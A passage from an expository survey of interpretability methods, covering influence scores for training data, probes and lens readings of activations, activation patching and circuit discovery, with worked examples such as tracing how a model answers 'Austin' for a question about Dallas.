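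For a well-known fact, it therefore makes more sense to ask how much the answer depended on all the documents that state it than on any single one. But finding them all is difficult because text searches miss paraphrases and translations. Ruis and colleagues found documents in Spanish, Portuguese and French among the influential sources of answers that the models gave in English. Parts of a network can also duplicate one another, and when they do, removing one part at a time is misleading for the same reason.

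### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers can't retrain a large model for every document, but they can remove a group of highly ranked documents and retrain a small model once. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 8,000 examples from a reading test, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest. Accuracy was 38 percent without those examples, compared with 57 percent after removing 2,000 random examples and 43 percent after removing those chosen by gradients alone. This supports using EK-FAC to find examples that matter, but the researchers could not feasibly run the same check on pretraining.

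*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn 15 points of English grammar. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but the same sentence with "herself" is not. For each point, the researchers set aside all sentences that directly showed the construction and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the training text. They then trained new models without them, which was feasible because the models had only about 67 million parameters.

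Accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every point of grammar and all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences most similar in vocabulary lowered accuracy less, so shared words could not explain the effect. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar had a median effect of only 0.3 points. A model can therefore depend on text that never contains the pattern being tested, much as the slope answers seemed to depend on worked examples with other numbers.

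Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked fine-tuning examples by scores estimating their influence on whether a model declines unanswerable questions. In four models with one to seven billion parameters, they deleted the 2.5 percent of examples at either end of the ranking or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and often were no larger than the effects of changing random examples. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples changed the models' behavior strongly, and more than rewriting random ones did. The scores therefore identified relevant examples but did not predict the effect of removing them.

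Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of the data and got much clearer results, possibly because their models had learned everything from the dataset being edited. Luo and colleagues used models that were already pretrained, which may have learned the same information as in the deleted examples during pretraining or from other fine-tuning examples.

Errors also arise when the formula does not match how the model was trained. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow the training run step by step instead of using only the final model. Most of these methods assume a simple rule for updating the parameters, SGD, but developers usually train language models with a different rule, AdamW. The researchers compared the methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. At the highest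 learning rate they tried, using the right rule raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At a lower learning rate, where each step changes the parameters less, the Llama correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Even a method that uses the right rule can therefore rank examples quite inaccurately under some training settings.

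In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence methods on pretraining, for both grammar and factual knowledge. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without certain kinds of text. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. A high-scoring document for "Vimmerby" might therefore have contributed to the answer without including the fact that Lindgren was born there.

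#### Different methods, different documents

The choice of method also affects which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) from separate models, or only shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately in how they ranked the training examples, while agreement between different kinds was low.

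Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only when one used shared words and the other used vectors that represent meaning.

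Different kinds of method can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Gradient methods estimate an effect of training, while methods based on shared words find text that resembles the question, so a list of similar documents is not a reliable approximation of the list of influential ones. If two gradient methods also disagree about the top documents, the best way to choose between them is to remove each method's top documents in turn and retrain a smaller model, though this shows only what the smaller model depended on.

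### From documents to mechanisms

Influence scores can help distinguish the mechanisms that could have produced an answer. If the most influential documents for the answer "Sweden" are biographies of Astrid Lindgren, the model has probably stored the fact. If they are about other people called Lindgren, it may be relying on the name. For a sum, slight influence from many documents about the same type of problem suggests that the model generalized, while strong influence from one document containing the same sum suggests that it memorized the answer.

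These patterns are only suggestive. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that scores calculated for a single prompt tend to favor documents with similar wording. Biographies of other Lindgrens could rank highly for this reason alone, even if the model had stored the birthplace. A page of worked slope problems might mainly have taught the model how to lay out its steps.

The more basic difficulty is that influence scores describe how training shaped the model, and the same documents could have produced several mechanisms. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the same kind of training data sometimes led to copying and sometimes to recall. Generalizing mechanisms can also differ. Texts about addition could lead one network to add digit by digit and another to turn the numbers into angles, as the clock-arithmetic network did. The list of influential texts might be much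 the same for both networks.

#### Tracing a part of the network to its training data

Some researchers link training documents to internal mechanisms by replacing the answer in the influence formula with a measurement taken inside the network. Kowal and colleagues use the strength of a direction in the activations, such as one that a probe has linked to a concept. They replace $f$ with $v \cdot a_\ell(x)$, where $v$ is the direction and $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The score then estimates how much a training document strengthened that signal.

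They tested this on models fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half bad, such as incorrect medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, retraining without the examples that had the highest concept scores reduced this behavior more than retraining without those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply the idea to single attention heads. They choose a measure $f_{\text{part}}$ of how well a head does its job, and calculate influence using only that head's parameters $\theta_{\text{part}}$:

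$$I(x) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{part}}} L(x)^{\top}\, H_{\text{part}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{part}}} f_{\text{part}}$$

The study mainly examined induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. In four small Pythia models, the training text that most influenced these heads was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or a string like "AczgAczgAczg".

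The researchers then changed the training data during the period when the heads normally develop. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads' development, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which supports the view that the heads contribute to that ability.

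So the scores identified text that helps build a known part of the network. But the heads eventually became about equally strong with and without the selected samples, and they continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples in the period. The repetitive text affected how soon the heads formed, but no small set of documents was necessary for them to form. This is the redundancy problem again, and it is probably common for general mechanisms, because they help predict so much of the training text.

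The method also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen head. Induction heads depend on earlier heads that pass on information about the preceding token, and a document may have helped mainly by shaping those earlier heads. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the influence along the whole path, but then they could not separate the effects on the earlier and later heads.

Such a method helps explain a single answer only after someone has found the part of the network that produced it. The text that most influenced one induction head also influenced other induction heads, about ten times as strongly as it influenced heads with different functions. Training data can therefore help explain why a model can copy a repeated word, but not which induction heads copied it in a particular answer. Identifying those heads requires the activations the network computed for that prompt.

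## Reading intermediate results from the model's activations

To complete "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a model can first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. It could also recall a stored answer to the whole question, or output "Austin" because that name often appears near "Dallas". Only the first method requires the model to identify Texas. If Texas appears in the activations before Austin, that is evidence that the model worked out the answer in steps. Likewise, a model that adds 36 and 59 digit by digit needs the carry from 6 + 9 before it can get the tens digit right.

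*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that if one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer uses it, the result has to pass through the residual stream. But the result could be at any word position, and different layers may represent the same information differently, so researchers have to choose a layer, a position and a way of turning the activation vector into something readable.

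### Training a probe

To build a probe for the state, researchers collect questions about many cities. They run the model on each question, save the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and position, and label it with the correct state. They then fit a linear classifier:

$$P(\text{state} \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(A h + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each state, and multiplying a state's row by $h$ gives that state's score. The numbers in $b$ adjust for how common each state is, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. After testing the probe on questions it was not trained on, the researchers apply it to the question they want to explain. The result is a probability for each state, such as 0.91 for Texas and 0.04 for Oklahoma.

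Researchers usually read the activations at the last token of the subject, here "Dallas", and at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They typically train a separate probe for each layer. It is best to choose the layer and position using other prompts, because some readings can match by chance. A model with 32 layers and a 12-token prompt gives 384 readings, and if each were a random guess among 50 states, about eight would be Texas.

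### Using the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step after an earlier layer, needs no training. For the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The reading for one prompt is a grid with one cell for each layer and position, and each cell lists the highest-ranked tokens. To look for an intermediate result such as "Texas", researchers record its rank in each cell.

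The logit lens works well in late layers, but middle layers often represent information in a form that the final scoring step cannot decode. In one model studied in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded only 5 to 8 percent of cases correctly in the middle layers. A tuned lens, which uses a learned translation for each layer, raised this to between 30 and 36 percent. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to research cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

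The tuned lens can miss intermediate steps because researchers train it to match the model's final output. It can therefore learn to predict the answer from a vector that contains only the intermediate result. For the Dallas question, it might show "Austin" at a layer where the model has computed only Texas.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that avoids this, the Jacobian lens. They measured how a tiny change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vectors at that position and later ones, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

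$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ translates a vector from layer $\ell$ into the form the final layer uses. Leaving it out gives the logit lens. The highest-ranked tokens are those the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

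When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. The number 21 reached the top rank about 71 percent of the way through the network, followed by 42 and, in the final layers, 49. A step-by-step calculation would produce the numbers in the same order.

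The Jacobian lens can also find words that the logit lens misses. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B had to think of a sport without naming it and wrote about a boot hitting a sphere. At one middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the main findings of Gurnee and colleagues held up in a replication on Qwen3.6-27B. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt on the much smaller GPT-2.

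Both lenses are limited to single tokens, so researchers need rules for longer names. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks up the first token of each important word, takes the best rank among them, and drops any token that two candidates share. Otherwise, "New" could count as evidence for both New York and New Mexico. The paper also excludes the last layer, because that layer contains the model's output.

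### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe can predict "Texas" from the activations at the word "Dallas" even if the model never computed "Texas". The activations identify the word "Dallas", and the probe could have learned during its own training that Dallas is in Texas.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how well a probe can learn a task by memorization. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probes to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random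 tags.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network predicted parts of speech about as well as the linear probe but was much better at memorizing, though the linear probe also memorized a lot. Reducing the number of hidden units, penalizing large weights and using fewer training sentences all made probes for parts of speech more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, did not reliably do so.

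Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have done better only because words are easier to recognize there. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that one cannot tell whether the probe relied on the relevant information or on something else. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

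*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are relatively trivial and unlike natural language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations. This penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to reach high accuracy.

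For the Dallas question, a simpler check is to test the probe on cities outside its training set. A probe that has only memorized pairs of cities and states will fail. This check is less useful for sums, because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, and a probe can learn to add those itself. For this reason, *Reason to Rote* (Du et al.) uses the logit lens for its additions.

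An activation's position in the text can also inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought would recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the text succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

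### Information that the model does not use

Even if a probe reads information that the model itself computed, the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse at its task. They repeatedly trained probes and deleted the directions the probes relied on, until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Du and colleagues later used the same repeated training and deletion for the questions about mentors and crushes.

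They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
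| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found that a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the property mattered to BERT's performance. For example, a probe could tell where phrases start with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance.

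The last row of the table is less informative than it looks, because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two other ways to remove a property. One of them, LEACE, uses a single calculation to remove everything a linear probe could read about the property.

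The result for phrases also has limits, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. So a model may use a piece of information for one task and not for another.

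Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer example of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it passages in languages such as Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. When the researchers replaced the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the French sentence, so those two tasks didn't depend on the signal, even though the lens reading was much the same in all four.

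A model can also compute a correct result and then output something else. The addition network of Du and colleagues often did this when it gave a memorized wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens to locate the later layers where models counting letters suppressed the correct count.

### Reading whether a model recalls or reasons

Some researchers look for a signal that shows whether the model is recalling or reasoning, rather than for a particular intermediate result. Such a signal would be very useful for explaining single answers, because researchers would not need to know the steps in advance.

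Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with seven to nine billion parameters. They put school mathematics problems in a reasoning group and questions about facts in a memory group. For MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, and questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning group. The researchers then subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other, at the last token of the question:

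$$r_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reasoning}}(h_\ell) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{memory}}(h_\ell), \qquad s(x) = \frac{r_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x)}{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far the activation for question $x$ lies in the reasoning direction. Reasoning questions mostly scored positive and memory questions negative. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, scored near the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between this score and GPT-4o's rating was 0.84 for Llama and 0.75 for Mistral.

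Adding a multiple of $r_\ell$ to the activations raised accuracy on the reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro from 24.2 to 33.5 percent for Llama and from 29.2 to 44.7 percent for Gemma, but only from 20.8 to 21.7 percent for Mistral. Pushing the activations the other way improved accuracy on memory questions. The direction therefore affects the models' answers, though the researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question and tuned the strength on separate questions.

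#### What the direction separates

The method scores every prompt, but Hong and colleagues mainly report correlations and plots, not how often the score classifies a prompt correctly. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured this accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. A single direction classified 99.75 percent of the prompts correctly.

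However, a classifier given only a list of the words in each prompt was right 96 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the test, a classifier could reach about 96.5 percent using only the length of the prompt. Nabi reduced the differences in length, but mathematics problems and factual questions still use different words. The direction may therefore largely reflect surface features of the question. It also changed when the model had further training with reinforcement learning. The new direction separated the groups almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Researchers would therefore have to find the direction again for each version of a model.

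The larger problem is that the labels describe the question, not how the model answered it. If a model has memorized the answer to a leaked mathematics problem, the problem is still labeled as reasoning, and a classifier that predicts this label counts as correct. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) found that early and middle layers mainly supported recall, while deeper layers mainly supported reasoning, but this is also a difference between kinds of task.

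The most interesting prompts are those where the score and the label disagree. Hong and colleagues collected 184 such questions that Llama had answered incorrectly. When they pushed the activations toward the side that matched GPT-4o's rating, Llama answered 21 percent of the questions correctly. This is some evidence that the activations had been on the wrong side. But the questions were multiple-choice and Llama had started with every answer wrong, so almost any change to the model would have corrected some of them.

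Another test compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that may have leaked into training data, with versions of the same problems that used different numbers. Pushing the activations away from reasoning hurt accuracy more on the new versions. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly memorized the originals, but the new versions may just be more sensitive to any disturbance. The result is also an average over many problems, so it doesn't show how a model produced a particular answer.

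Keeping the task the same is more informative, and Yu and colleagues did this with documents that a model may have seen in training. Their method uses activations to detect which documents the model saw. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models, while methods based on output probabilities scored at most 0.60. But the method does not show whether the model recalled a given answer.

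### How much one reading says about one answer

A positive reading is strong evidence for step-by-step work only if it would be rare when the model recalls the answer. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{steps} \mid \text{reading})}{P(\text{recall} \mid \text{reading})} = \frac{P(\text{steps})}{P(\text{recall})} \times \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{steps})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{recall})}$$

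As a made-up example, suppose that before looking, we think the model is equally likely to have worked in steps or recalled the answer. Suppose also that "Texas" can be read from the activations in 90 percent of cases where the model works in steps and in 60 percent where it recalls the answer. Finding "Texas" then raises the probability that the model worked in steps only from 50 to 60 percent.

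The second figure may well be high, because models retrieve facts about a name before the context determines which ones are needed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of Michael Jordan, where the model retrieves both basketball and Chicago at the token "Jordan", before either is needed. Texas might appear at "Dallas" in the same way, regardless of the rest of the prompt. One can check this with prompts that mention Dallas but do not require its state. A sequence like 21, 42, 49 is better evidence of calculation, because a model is unlikely to produce 42 if it is only recalling 49.

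Even then, the model may have computed the steps and also recalled the answer. To find out whether it used an intermediate result, researchers have to change that result and see whether the answer changes to match. In the spider example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

An intermediate result may be present even when the reading doesn't show it. Lincroft and colleagues note that a model can rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Gurnee and colleagues observed this when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke the lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared and the model answered correctly.

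A model may also use a general method whose steps differ from the ones researchers look for. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use the digit-by-digit procedure it described when it added 36 and 59, so if researchers had looked for a carry and found none, that would not have shown that the model had memorized the sum.

Failing to find an intermediate result is more useful evidence if the same tool reliably finds such results for similar questions whose answers the model cannot have stored. With the invented numbers above, failing to find Texas would lower the probability that the model worked in steps from 50 to 20 percent, a bigger change than finding it would make. If a probe finds the state for nearly every obscure town but not for Dallas, the model probably reached "Austin" without identifying Texas first.

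## Replacing activations to test which parts the answer needed

Researchers usually test whether a model used "Texas" when it completed "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" with "Austin" by activation patching. They replace some of the model's activations on this prompt with activations from a second, contrasting prompt.

### One patch, step by step

A suitable contrast is the same sentence with "Oakland", which the model should complete with "Sacramento". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researcher then takes these steps:

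1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and record the logits for "Austin" and "Sacramento".
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at "Dallas", with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered activation.
4. Compare the logits with those from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other part of interest.

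The usual measure is the logit difference $Y = z_{\text{Austin}} - z_{\text{Sacramento}}$. If $x$ is the Dallas prompt and $x'$ the Oakland prompt, the steps above patch from $x'$ into $x$, which researchers call noising. Patching from $x$ into $x'$ is denoising. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give formulas for the two effects of a part $M$, which in simplified notation are

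$$\text{noising}(M) = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\, M \leftarrow M(x')\big)$$

$$\text{denoising}(M) = Y\big(x';\, M \leftarrow M(x)\big) - Y(x')$$

The arrow means the researcher overwrites the part's activation with the one from the other prompt. Noising tests whether the model needed the original activation to prefer "Austin". Denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore the preference in a run on the Oakland prompt.

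In a hypothetical example, $Y$ is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt, a difference of 8. Noising one MLP layer lowers $Y$ from 4 to −2, an effect of 6, or 75 percent of the difference. Denoising the same layer raises $Y$ from −4 to 1, an effect of 5, or 62.5 percent.

The two directions can give completely different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The contrast prompt is a string of random words.

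| Part patched | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head that copies "Nobel" | Breaks the answer | Has no effect |
| Neuron that combines the words | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer |

Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects both words. Denoising a late part can therefore be enough to restore the answer even though earlier parts did most of the computation. When two parts can each produce the answer alone, denoising identifies both, but noising them one at a time misses them because the other part still produces the answer.

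Path patching passes the replaced activation to only one later part of the network, while the rest receives the original. This can show whether an attention head affects the answer directly or only through a later MLP layer.

### How the contrast determines what the test finds

Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" identifies the parts that handle the city, the state and the name of its capital. Changing "capital" to "river" leaves the state the same, so the parts that work out that Dallas is in Texas have similar activations in both prompts, and patching them hardly changes the answer. Patching the parts that determine which fact about Texas the model retrieves has a large effect. Neither change identifies the parts that make the model answer with a place name, because the correct answer to all the prompts is a place name.

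A badly chosen contrast can fail to separate the candidate mechanisms. If we replace Astrid Lindgren with Agatha Christie, both the stored birthplace and the sound of the name change, so a patch that changes the answer from "Sweden" to "England" would fit recall and the shortcut equally well. Charles Lindbergh, who was born in Detroit, makes a better contrast because his surname also sounds Swedish. If patching activations from his name changes the answer from "Sweden" to "Detroit", the sound of the surname can't explain the change.

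Heimersheim and Nanda show that different contrasting prompts can reveal different parts of a mechanism. Their example is indirect object identification, a standard test case in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the names to other names reveals the parts that represent the names. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the answer and reveals the parts that track which person should receive the milk, including that person's position in the sentence. They recommend narrow contrasts for finding parts and a wide range of contrasts for checking a finished explanation.

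### Choosing the replacement and the measure

Researchers can also remove an activation's contribution without a contrast prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Both remove everything the activation carries, including information about the language and the type of sentence, so a large effect shows only that something in it mattered. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless the unit is normally at zero. Zeros and averages also tend to put the network in a more unusual state than activations from a real prompt do.

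Causal tracing, which Saynova and colleagues used, adds random noise to the prompt's word vectors, and its results depend on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still give the correct answer, so there is no lost answer to restore.

The choice of measure can change the results as much as the choice of replacement. A part that adds 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by 40 percentage points if the model was undecided, or by 1 point if it was already nearly certain. Accuracy is cruder still, since it credits only the part that changes the top answer and ignores all other contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because contributions to the residual stream add up in it almost linearly. But it can also mislead in denoising. The model starts out strongly favoring "Sacramento", so a patch that merely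 damages the model lowers that logit and looks like support for "Austin". Checking the two logits separately helps catch this error.

### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching requires a separate run for each part. On a single prompt this is often affordable. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has only 234 attention heads and MLP layers. Individual connections are a different matter, since Llama-3.1-8B has about a million of them by the count of Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For these, researchers estimate the effect from gradients:

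$$\text{change in } Y \approx \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation that one part sends to another. The gradient measures how $Y$ responds to a tiny change in $a$, and the formula assumes that $Y$ responds at the same rate to the whole replacement. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every connection.

The response is often not constant, so a popular method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this gives every point the same weight, even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

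$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a^k}, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a^k}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 4 and 0. EAP-IG gives 2, while CEAP gives 3.6. When Wu and colleagues repeated their searches with new samples of prompts, CEAP's results were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's, and often more so.

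Different approximations can give very different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on five models and six tasks. It measured the overlap between two sets of results as the number of parts they shared divided by the number of parts that appeared in either. The two methods' results for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's results for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For a single answer, it therefore makes sense to use gradients to find candidates and exact patches to check them.

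### Building a circuit and scoring it

Researchers turn a list of effects into a circuit by keeping the parts or connections that matter and discarding the rest. The search method ACDC goes through the connections one by one, replaces the value each carries with the value from the contrast prompt, and drops the connection if the model's output barely changes. Gradient methods score all the connections, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

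To test a circuit $C$, researchers let it process the original prompt while everything outside it keeps its activations from the contrast prompt. Its faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ the whole network and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. In the Dallas example, $m(G)$ is 4 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −4. A circuit that reaches 3 scores 7/8, or 0.875. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer.

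Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough to produce the answer. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace its activations and let the rest of the model respond normally. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss.

Faithfulness also depends on what researchers leave intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". When they left intact only the connections that appeared in the circuits for every type of word they tested, accuracy was between 12 and 62 percent, depending on the model. When they also left intact every other connection from the same parts, as many studies do, accuracy rose to between 51 and 99 percent.

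A circuit built by measuring each part's effect on the answer can miss earlier steps. Mueller explains why with the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would have survived without the boulder too. Similarly, one part of a network can affect a second part that affects the answer, yet have no measurable effect on the answer.

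Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4". The circuit contained a counting-up feature (a direction in the activations that responds to one recognizable property), but nothing seemed to feed it. Measuring effects on this feature instead of on the answer revealed the missing steps. Features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The published circuit also combined two mechanisms, one that counts up and one that copies earlier parts of the list.

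### Circuits for many prompts and for one

Most published circuits are averages over hundreds of prompts. Rai and colleagues tested what this averaging can hide by mixing two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently: addition and remembering which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits they found.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
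|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

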